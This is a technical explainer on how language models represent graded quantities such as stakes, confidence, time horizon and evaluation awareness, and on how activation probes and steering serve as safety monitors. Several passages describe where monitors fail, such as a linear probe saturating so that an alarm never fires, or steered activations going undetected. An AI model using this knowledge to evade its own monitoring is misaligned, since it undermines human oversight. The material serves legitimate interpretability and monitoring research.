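# How language models represent time, risk, confidence and oversight internally, and how monitors can read them

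## Activations, probes, steering and graded quantities

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained small classifiers on activations to find out what information they carry. Developers have also adopted this method for safety monitors, which are programs that check a model while it runs and flag trouble. Activations give these monitors evidence beyond the text the model writes.

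Much of this work treats its target as a yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement is true. But much of what a monitor might be used to measure comes in degrees, and four such quantities bear directly on safety.

One graded quantity is time, meaning how far ahead the model is looking. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. In other prompts they varied the horizon, the moment at which the outcome counts, from seconds to centuries. A second quantity is confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a model that writes "the capital of Australia is Sydney". The capital is Canberra, and the model's activations may or may not carry some sign of the error. A third is perceived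 oversight, the probability the model assigns to being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared prompts that open with "You are talking to a real user:" to prompts that open with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". A fourth is stakes, the size of the consequences. The training data for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) includes a high-stakes complaint that negligence at a building site endangers everyone there and a low-stakes squabble over where to eat dinner.

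### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to what is already there. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

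h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (Attention also takes in the vectors of the earlier tokens.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

From here on, "activation" means the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. We can picture each activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

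A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed lines through the space at any angle to the coordinate axes. An activation's position along a direction is a single number, called its projection, which researchers can treat as an amount. Several directions together span a subspace, a flat slice of the space with few dimensions. One layer can store information in one subspace, for a later layer to read, without disturbing the information in other subspaces.

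### Probes

A probe is a small trained function, usually linear, that predicts a quantity from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labeled texts and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, often the last token. The researcher then fits the probe on some of the examples and tests it on the rest, without changing the model.

For a yes-or-no label the usual choice is logistic regression:

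p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one per dimension, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for positive examples and low for negative ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. The weights w define a direction. A simpler method finds a direction without training. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts, subtracted the "AI evaluator" activation from the "real user" activation in each pair, and averaged the differences. An activation's score is its projection onto that average.

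The standard measure for such a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three high-stakes messages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two low-stakes messages score 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a high-stakes message with a low-stakes one, and the high-stakes message scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC is no evidence that a score of 0.6 means moderate stakes.

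When the label is an amount, researchers often fit a ridge regression, which minimises the squared error of the prediction w·h + b with a penalty on large weights. They score it by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A probe's R² is 0 if it always guesses the mean and 1 if its predictions are perfect. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), linear probes on the late layers predicted numerical scores that appeared in the prompt with an R² above 0.85. The probes were trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the other 20%.

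Ordered levels are discrete like classes but ranked like amounts, so the choice of probe builds in an assumption about their spacing. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) compares probes on the proficiency levels of language learners. Linear regression puts the levels on one line at equal steps. Ordinal regression keeps the line but lets the steps differ, while multi-class logistic regression fits each level separately and ignores their order. Some studies use both classification and regression. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a logistic probe sorts medical claims into four grades of evidence, and a ridge regression on the ranks 1 to 4 gives a single "grade direction". A ridge probe with one output always returns a single direction, whatever the shape of the model's representation.

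Linear probes can also overfit. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen examples, a probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Testing on unseen examples guards against this. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also recommends a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and check how much better the real probe performs.

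### Steering

Steering means changing activations while the model runs to see how its behaviour changes. In linear steering the researcher picks a layer and adds a multiple of one fixed vector v:

h_new = h + αv

The vector can be a probe's weights or a difference of averages, and α sets the strength. If a larger α reliably produces, for example, more patient choices, then the direction has some causal influence on patience. A related test removes information by subtracting the part of h that lies along the probe's direction. A drop in performance suggests that the model relied on that information. If performance doesn't drop, the test is inconclusive, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

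Steering with too large an α pushes activations outside the range the model normally produces and degrades the output. At some settings, Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from one model. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector can work through side effects that have little to do with the intended concept. The best layer for reading a quantity can also differ from the best layer for changing it. In the model Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied, probes for temporal preference performed best at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22.

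### Curves and the subspaces that hold them

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to look at a set of activations. It finds the direction along which the activations spread out most, then repeatedly finds the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first few directions, called components, define a subspace small enough to plot or intervene on. But PCA ranks directions only by spread, and the quantity of interest may account for very little of it.

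Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used PCA to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents the number of characters so far in the current line. The model can continue text wrapped at a fixed width, which requires tracking this count. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which formed a single twisting curve in that six-dimensional subspace.

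The curve is one-dimensional, since a single number, the count, fixes a position on it, but it lies in a six-dimensional subspace because it bends through six independent directions. Similarly, a kilometre post is enough to locate a car on a mountain road that winds through three dimensions. A smooth curve like this, or a surface if two numbers vary, is called a manifold when its points correspond to the values of a quantity. Manifold steering moves an activation along the fitted curve instead of along a straight line.

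A linear probe for the same character count reached an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues warn against inferring that the model stores the count on a straight line. A linear probe can also work well when the count lies along a curve, just as height alone locates a climber on a spiral staircase quite well because it rises steadily with every step.

Papers also differ in which dimension they report. Cho and colleagues distinguish the dimension of the surface on which activations lie, the dimension of the subspace that best separates correct from incorrect answers (two to eight in their models), and the number of dimensions in which an intervention flips the predicted correctness (at most five).

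Another common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called dictionary features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

### Decodable, continuous, used

A successful probe shows that a quantity is decodable, meaning that someone outside the model can recover it from the activations. The claims that the model represents the quantity continuously and that it uses the quantity each need separate evidence, though people often infer them from decodability alone.

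Researchers usually fit a curve through a handful of averages and interpolate between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that every point on such a curve represents a meaningful value. They argue that supporting this assumption requires showing that intermediate activations occur naturally and that they affect behaviour as intermediate values should. Chris Olah had earlier suggested a test of this kind in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation.

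Early probing work largely assumed that models use the information probes find in them, as Belinkov noted in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. Removing dictionary features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Models can also use information that probes barely detect. In experiments on image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's count, although probes could recover little count information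 from those activations.

How much of this matters depends on what the monitor is for. A simple alarm only needs the quantity to be decodable, and Barez and colleagues defend probes for detection on that ground. A monitor that reports how high the stakes are must also be accurate in the middle of the scale. Anyone who wants to predict or change what the model does next needs to know that the model uses the quantity.

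### Five risk levels, placed three ways

The three main hypotheses about the shape of a graded quantity are that it is one direction, a continuous curve in a small subspace, or a set of separate states. A model might distinguish five levels of risk, from 1 (trivial) to 5 (catastrophic), with the activations for each level clustered around a typical point.

If a model represents risk as a single direction, the points for the five risk levels lie on a straight line, equally spaced in the simplest case. A message whose risk is midway between levels 3 and 4 then falls midway between their points. With equal spacing, adding the same vector always raises the risk by one level, and a probe trained only on levels 1 and 5 reads the levels between them correctly.

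If risk is a continuous curve, the points lie along a bend, say a half circle with level 1 at the left end, 3 at the top and 5 at the right end. Intermediate risks still have their place, on the arc. But linear steering from 1 to 5 now cuts through the centre of the circle, where no level lies, and a probe trained on the two ends registers only how far left or right a point is. With its scale set so that the ends read 1 and 5, simple trigonometry gives its readings:

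| True level | Straight line | Half circle | Three-quarter circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

On the half circle, the levels stay in the correct order, but the spacing between them is wrong. On the more strongly bent curve, level 2 gets a lower risk reading than level 1.

If the levels are separate states, the activations form five clusters with almost nothing between them. The clusters may still lie in order along a line or an arc, so a plot of the five averages can look exactly like the other two cases. The difference is in the gaps between clusters. A message of intermediate risk falls in cluster 3 or cluster 4, and steering from one to the other changes the behaviour little at first and then quite suddenly. Gupta and colleagues report such a pattern for the days of the week,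 which form seven states in a circle.

A model may well represent different quantities as different shapes in its activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists a line for temperature and age, a circle for days and a helix for years, all at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

If the examples come only from levels 1 and 5, we can't distinguish a line, an arc and a pair of clusters, because all three yield the same probe and AUROC. Most safety probes so far have been trained on data of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, then dropped every message that scored 4 to 7 from both the training and test data. This made the labels cleaner but left the middle of the scale untested.

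## The view that a graded quantity is one direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in activation space. The simplest way to apply this to a graded quantity, such as stakes or confidence, is to suppose that the model stores the quantity as a position along one fixed direction. A monitor could then read the quantity with a single dot product (multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results), and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations would raise or lower it.

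### Where the hypothesis comes from

The idea predates the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so one vector seemed to capture the difference between male and female. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the term "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper about people placing numbers along an imaginary line. The term's current meaning comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

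The strong version of the hypothesis says that all the features a network uses are directions. Models place the days of the week on a circle, which is a counterexample. The weak version says that some features are directions, which is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims linearity to name the model, layer, feature and dataset. Their example is a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%. Similarly, whether "stakes" lies on a line may depend on whose stakes the labels describe.

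Much of the evidence in the survey concerns two-sided properties such as sentiment and truthfulness, but some concerns graded quantities. Linear probes on Llama 2 and Pythia models recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books, all of which have known values along the whole scale.

### Why a dot product gives an amount

Suppose a model stores an amount a along a direction f of length 1, and let r be everything else in the activation:

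h = r + a·f

The dot product of f with h is then a plus the dot product of f with r. If r is at right angles to f, the second term is zero and the result is a. Otherwise, other features affect the result. Applying a threshold to the same number turns it into a class label.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the projection rises whenever the property does. Under this form, a monitor could use the projection to rank examples by the property, but equal differences in projection might not mean equal differences in the property. Braun (2025) notes in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that the relation may also flatten out, so that beyond some point moving further along the direction changes the meaning very little.

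Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, defines linearity differently. By his definition, features combine by addition and a feature's intensity scales its vector. A feature may then have several dimensions. On a circle of weekdays, for example, each point has its own ray running out from zero. A text that is more strongly about Tuesday lies farther along Tuesday's ray, and changing the day changes the angle. Higher stakes could likewise make a vector longer or turn it towards another, and only the change in length fits the one-direction view.

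One reason to expect models to use directions is that a later layer can read a direction in one step, because most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of many dot products. Another is that a layer can store many features as directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that this number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons while the next layer can still read the features linearly.

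A single direction is attractive for monitoring because reading it takes little compute. In Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 4,096 multiplications per token, about one two-millionth of the number the model itself performs.

### A direction from two averages

The usual way to find a direction is the difference of average activations, which needs no labels beyond membership in one of two groups, say high-stakes and low-stakes messages:

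v = (mean of high group) − (mean of low group)

Whatever the groups have in common cancels out, and random variation within each group affects the averages less as they include more examples. Any other systematic difference between the groups remains, so if the high-stakes messages are also longer, v is partly a direction for length.

A few hundred examples are enough to make v stable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors from repeated random samples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was above 0.99 with 200 to 500 examples, but the vectors varied widely with 5 to 30. The 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used for evaluation awareness fall in that lower range.

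A fixed vector has an advantage even if the true shape is more complicated because, as Braun explains, it has much less room to overfit a small training set than a flexible function does. But two averages determine a line wherever the intermediate values lie, so the line can't show whether the true shape is curved.

### Probe weights and steering vectors

Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of 4,096 numbers, and researchers often use one as the other. But they serve different purposes, and the best list for one can be poor for the other.

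Take activations with only two numbers. The first rises with both stakes a and message length n, and the second rises with length alone:

h = (a + n, n)

One more unit of stakes moves the activation by (1, 0), so (1, 0) is the right steering vector. The difference between the average activations of high-stakes and low-stakes messages points in this direction if both groups have the same average length. Used as a probe, however, (1, 0) returns a + n, the sum of stakes and length. The right probe weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves a. Steering with those weights would change length as well as stakes, because adding them to the activation gives (a + n + 1, n − 1), the activation of a message with two more units of stakes and one less of length.

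Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the difference between steering vectors and probes by how each transforms under a change of coordinates. If a matrix A transforms every activation, a steering vector v becomes Av, but probe weights w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to keep giving the same readings. In the example, multiplying the first coordinate by ten turns the steering vector (1, 0) into (10, 0) and the probe (1, −1) into (0.1, −1). Similarly, changing the unit from metres to centimetres multiplies the number for a distance by a hundred and divides a price per unit of distance by a hundred.

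Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding probe weights to an activation a "type mismatch". They study the final layer, where the activation directly sets the probabilities of the next token. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation into a probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors, adds the probe weights there, and converts back. They prove that this reaches a chosen probe reading with the least possible change to the predicted probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one test, they used a probe for third-person verbs to steer Gemma-3-4B from "maintain" towards "maintains". Adding the probe weights to the activation shifted some probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, and dual steering did not. Their theory covers two-valued concepts, so it leaves open what steering partway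 along a graded one should look like.

The meaning of a steering coefficient depends partly on convention. Yao and colleagues point out that some steering methods rescale their vectors to a common length and others don't, so a coefficient of 2 may represent very different steering strengths in different papers.

### A half circle that scores like a line

The earlier half-circle table assumed a probe trained only on the two ends. With training examples from all along the curve, a straight-line probe does better. Let a quantity t run evenly from 0 to π, and place each value on a half circle:

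x = (cos t, sin t)

The lowest value sits at (1, 0), the middle one at (0, 1) and the highest at (−1, 0). The best straight-line prediction of t gives sin t no weight, since sin t is the same at equal distances either side of the middle. That leaves cos t. The variance of t is π²/12, the variance of cos t is 1/2, and their covariance is −2/π. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of cos t, or −4/π, so the prediction is

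predicted t = π/2 − (4/π) cos t

and the share of variance it explains is

R² = (2/π)² / (1/2 × π²/12) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

Most researchers would be pleased with that score. On a scale from 0 to 10, the prediction becomes 5 − 4.05 cos t, and the readings are:

| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.72 | 2.62 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 6.25 | 7.38 | 8.28 | 8.85 | 9.05 |

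The readings are in the right order throughout, and the typical error is only about 0.35 points. But the errors are largest at the extremes, where accuracy matters most for a safety monitor. A true 10 reads as 9.05, the highest reading possible on the curve, so an alarm set at 9.5 would never go off. The reading rises by only 0.2 when the true value goes from 9 to 10, compared with 1.25 from 5 to 6.

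Linear steering from one end to the other still passes through the centre, (0, 0), which is one radius from every point on the curve. The probe reads exactly 5 there, the same as at (0, 1), where the real 5 lies, so its output doesn't show that the activation has left the curve.

A straight line with a little random noise would give an R² of 0.986, but the character-count probe of Gurnee and colleagues scored almost the same on a curve. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish a line from a curve.

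Labelled examples from the middle of the scale make it easier to tell a line from a half circle. If a linear probe's errors come from random noise, they show no pattern when plotted against the true value. On the half circle, the errors swing from +0.95 at the bottom to about −0.4 near 3, then to +0.4 near 7 and −0.95 at the top. Another test compares the step from low to middle with the step from middle to high. The two steps are parallel on a line but at right angles on the half circle, where they are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point that separating values with a linear probe does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating them.

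### The reply that curves are locally straight

One direction is still a good approximation if a quantity varies over a short arc or if steering takes small steps, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. On a quarter circle, the best linear probe has an R² of 0.999 and misses the ends by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The straight path between the ends is at most 0.29 of a radius from the curve. For a one-point move on the original half circle, that gap is about 1% of a radius.

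The tangent to a curve at a point is the straight line that best matches the curve there. A surface of more dimensions has a set of such directions at each point, called the tangent space. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) use the tangent space to separate the linear parts of an activation from the curved ones. If a quantity is stored as a·f, the activation both varies along f and points along f, so it lies entirely in its own tangent space. On the half circle, the activation (cos t, sin t) is at right angles to the tangent (−sin t, cos t), so no part of it lies in the tangent space.

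The first test used a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53, which such networks do by representing numbers as points on circles, and to reproduce a short list of numbers. Keeping only the tangent part of each activation left the network able to reproduce the list, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. Keeping only the remainder had the reverse effect.

In full-size language models the results were more mixed. Mackey and colleagues used a tool that translates mid-layer activations into the words they make likely, and compared readouts from the whole activation with those from the tangent part and the remainder. In Qwen-2.5-7B the tangent part did at least as well as the whole on all six test sets. On arithmetic in OLMo-2-7B the remainder did better than the whole, and in Llama-3.2-3B each part did worse than the whole. The method is a heuristic that depends on where zero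 lies, and it works unusually well for circles centred on zero. None of the six test sets measured stakes, confidence or anything similar.

The local argument justifies short steps and linear readouts over short ranges. It doesn't justify using one direction to monitor the whole scale, because the tangent turns as the value changes. On the half circle, the tangent turns 18 degrees for each point on the ten-point scale.

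*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) offers a better defence by arguing that a model can place a quantity on a curve and still use only one direction of it. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the larger. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, yet changing an activation's position along a single direction was enough to change which number the model picked. For instance, after a successful swap of this position from a prompt about 60 and 10 into a prompt about 3 and 10, the model answers 3, as though the first number were still the larger. The model adds the two numbers' representations, each along its own direction, and a dozen neurons in two layers do much of the comparison.

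This experiment covered intermediate values, using numbers from 10 to 99. But picking the larger of two numbers requires only their order, and even the half circle keeps its order when flattened onto a line. Hindupur and colleagues also allow the position along the direction to be a nonlinear function of the number, so a monitor might still need to correct its reading to get the amounts right. They show that the direction is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs it, and they limit their claim to ordered quantities.

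### When linear steering is unreliable

Braun and colleagues tested how reliably adding a fixed vector steers the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, and measured how much the vector changed the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour. The vector raised this preference on average, but lowered it for about a third of the samples. In individual datasets, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

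In the same study, vectors for the same behaviour were built from seven styles of prompt. Some were nearly at right angles to each other, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they still performed about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has a single direction.

Steering worked best where the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed the same way and the two groups overlapped little along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets. The best predictor of steering's effect was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two group averages divided by the total variance within the groups, with a correlation of 0.76. A developer can compute this ratio from the training activations before steering,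 but the correlation was measured on multiple-choice questions and may not hold for free-form text.

Braun takes the failures as a sign that a straight line is too simple for many behaviours. That may be right, but a second experiment by Bhattarai and Alhanai suggests another explanation. They generated artificial activations in which the concept was a straight direction by construction, with other features mixed in as noise. The difference of averages still sometimes missed that direction, and the size of the error closely tracked the signal-to-noise ratio (a rank correlation of 0.91). A vector can therefore fail because the concept is curved or because the data gave a poor estimate of a straight one. The steering datasets can't distinguish these causes because each prompt came with only one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, with no intermediate answers.

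## The view that a graded quantity is a curve in a small subspace

A model may instead store a graded quantity as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. The most detailed example is the character-counting study by Gurnee and colleagues, who traced the count from the layers that compute it to the decision that depends on it. They had labels for every count from 1 to 150, so their evidence covers the middle of the scale, unlike the evidence for most safety probes.

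### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often wrap text at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to work out how many characters the current line holds, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits, using only a list of tokens of varying length. In the study's main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one, which ends in "also called", has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku starts a new line. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits.

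Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the mechanism with probes and interventions, but made little progress. In hindsight, they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They made more progress with dictionary features. Ten of these track the character count, each active over its own range. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, two features are active for most counts, one weakening as the other strengthens. The ranges get wider as the count rises.

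The overlap suggested that the features were pieces of a continuous curve. The average activations for each count do indeed lie on the twisting curve in six dimensions described earlier. Rebuilding the activations from only the ten features gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features. The features and the curve therefore describe the same thing, and the curve is the simpler description.

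The curve brought little benefit for reading the character count, though. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the linear probe's R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters. A set of 150 logistic probes, one per count, also had a typical error of 5. The argument for the curve depends instead on how the model uses the count.

Two interventions tested this use. In the first, the researchers deleted the part of the activation that lies in the subspace of the curve, at one early layer. This made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. In the second, they replaced one count with another. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and μ_c the average at some other count c, the new activation is

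a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The experiment covered a range of values for c and changed activations in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Because the experiment moved activations from one observed average to another, it does not show whether the path between them matters.

### Rotating one curve against another

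Haiku stores the line width on a second curve, which appears at the line-break tokens. It uses attention to compare the two curves and compute how much room is left. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another. The dot products of the results determine which earlier tokens the head draws information from. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices twist the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full.

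A circle shows why this works. Put count i at angle θi and width k at angle θk, and let the head rotate the count by a fixed offset ε:

(cos θ(i + ε), sin θ(i + ε)) · (cos θk, sin θk) = cos θ(k − i − ε)

The dot product peaks when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows steadily instead of peaking near the limit.

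Hindupur and colleagues' defence of the one-direction view is limited because their model only had to pick the larger of two numbers. One direction is enough for that, but a single dot product can detect that two numbers are close only if they are represented in at least two dimensions.

One such head is not enough, because its output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Haiku has several heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Their outputs add up to a new curve for the number of characters remaining, with evenly spaced values and 92% of its variance in two dimensions.

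At about 90% of the model's depth, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both curves are only slightly bent. The line should break if the next word is longer than the space left, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where it should break from those where it shouldn't. A boundary drawn from averages separated them in real text with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the remaining error arises because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word.

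The curve is also produced by several heads together. In the first layer, five heads each add a nearly straight piece, and the pieces sum to a curve. The outputs of these five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and those of eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to build a kind of optical illusion. Some counting heads also respond to "@@", a string that marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt, it drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones mostly came from code. A probe on the count would presumably be wrong here too, since it reads the model's estimate rather than the true count.

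### Why a rippled curve beats a line or 150 directions

Suppose a model stores 150 counts along a single direction, each a fixed step further out than the last. The steps must be large enough to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise, so the largest count needs a very long vector. Transformers also rescale activations before each layer reads them, which removes most of the information in their length and leaves mainly the angle to distinguish counts. A straight line covers at most 180 degrees as seen from zero, or 1.2 degrees per count on average.

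The opposite solution gives each count its own direction at right angles to all the others. The counts are then easy to tell apart, but representing one quantity takes 150 dimensions. The representation of 42 is also no more similar to that of 43 than to that of 140, so a small error in the estimate is as harmful as a large one.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between the two. Compare a plain circle with one that has an added ripple:

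plain: (cos t, sin t)

rippled: (cos t, sin t, cos 5t, sin 5t) / √2

If 150 counts are spaced evenly around each curve, neighbouring counts are 0.042 apart on the plain circle and 0.151 apart on the rippled one. The two extra dimensions make neighbours easier to separate by putting them 3.6 times farther apart, while every vector on both curves still has length 1.

The drawback is that some distant counts have similar representations. On the rippled curve, counts 15 apart have a cosine similarity of −0.10, but counts 30 apart have a similarity of 0.65. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found a fainter version of it in Haiku. They also showed that it is hard to avoid. They started from an ideal pattern in which each value resembles only its neighbours, which is possible with 150 dimensions, and found that its best approximation in five dimensions was a rippled curve with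 ringing. A monitor that compares an activation with stored examples could therefore mistake a distant value for a near one, though it would do better if it used the whole subspace to find the nearest point on the curve.

A monitor that uses the curve could also measure the model's confidence in its estimate. Gurnee and colleagues describe the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the activation's projection into the subspace as its confidence in that estimate. A linear probe combines the two into one number.

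A quantity should need more dimensions the more finely the model has to resolve it. Two dimensions are enough for the number of characters remaining, which has a smaller range than the character count. By the same argument, a model that only has to tell trivial stakes from serious ones should need little curvature in its representation of stakes, while one that plans over anything from seconds to centuries might need more in its representation of time.

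### Circles and helices in other models

Researchers first reported curved representations in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. These networks arranged the numbers in circles. In 2023 Yedidia found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, stores the position of each token on a helix. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models use circles for concepts in the text. They grouped similar dictionary features and found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open-weight model.

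They tested the model on questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They replaced its position on the weekday circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. However, a model can have a circle without being able to use it. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

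The activations for weekdays formed seven clusters with nothing between them, so Engels and colleagues also tested intermediate times, using phrases such as "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the activations for these phrases lay further round the circle, towards Tuesday. This doesn't show whether the model acts on them as intermediate times. Gupta and colleagues have since disputed that the weekday circle is continuous.

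Ordinary numbers have a more complicated curve. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number a as a mix of nine functions: a itself, and a sine and cosine for each of four periods T:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10, 100

With one period, the curve is an ordinary helix, which rises steadily as it circles. The period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. One test of the fit replaced the activation for a number with the fitted point for another number and measured how far the model's output moved towards the new sum. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the full activation moved the output by 8.34 units, the helix by 7.21 and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms by 3.09. Numbers left out of the fit also fell in their expected places. For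 some other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did less well than the same number of principal components, so the helix probably isn't the whole representation.

Later work weakens the inference that a model computes with a shape because the shape is present in its activations. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle for months, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. The month circle is present at the word "August" throughout, but at the token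 where the model does the addition, it appears only several layers after the addition.

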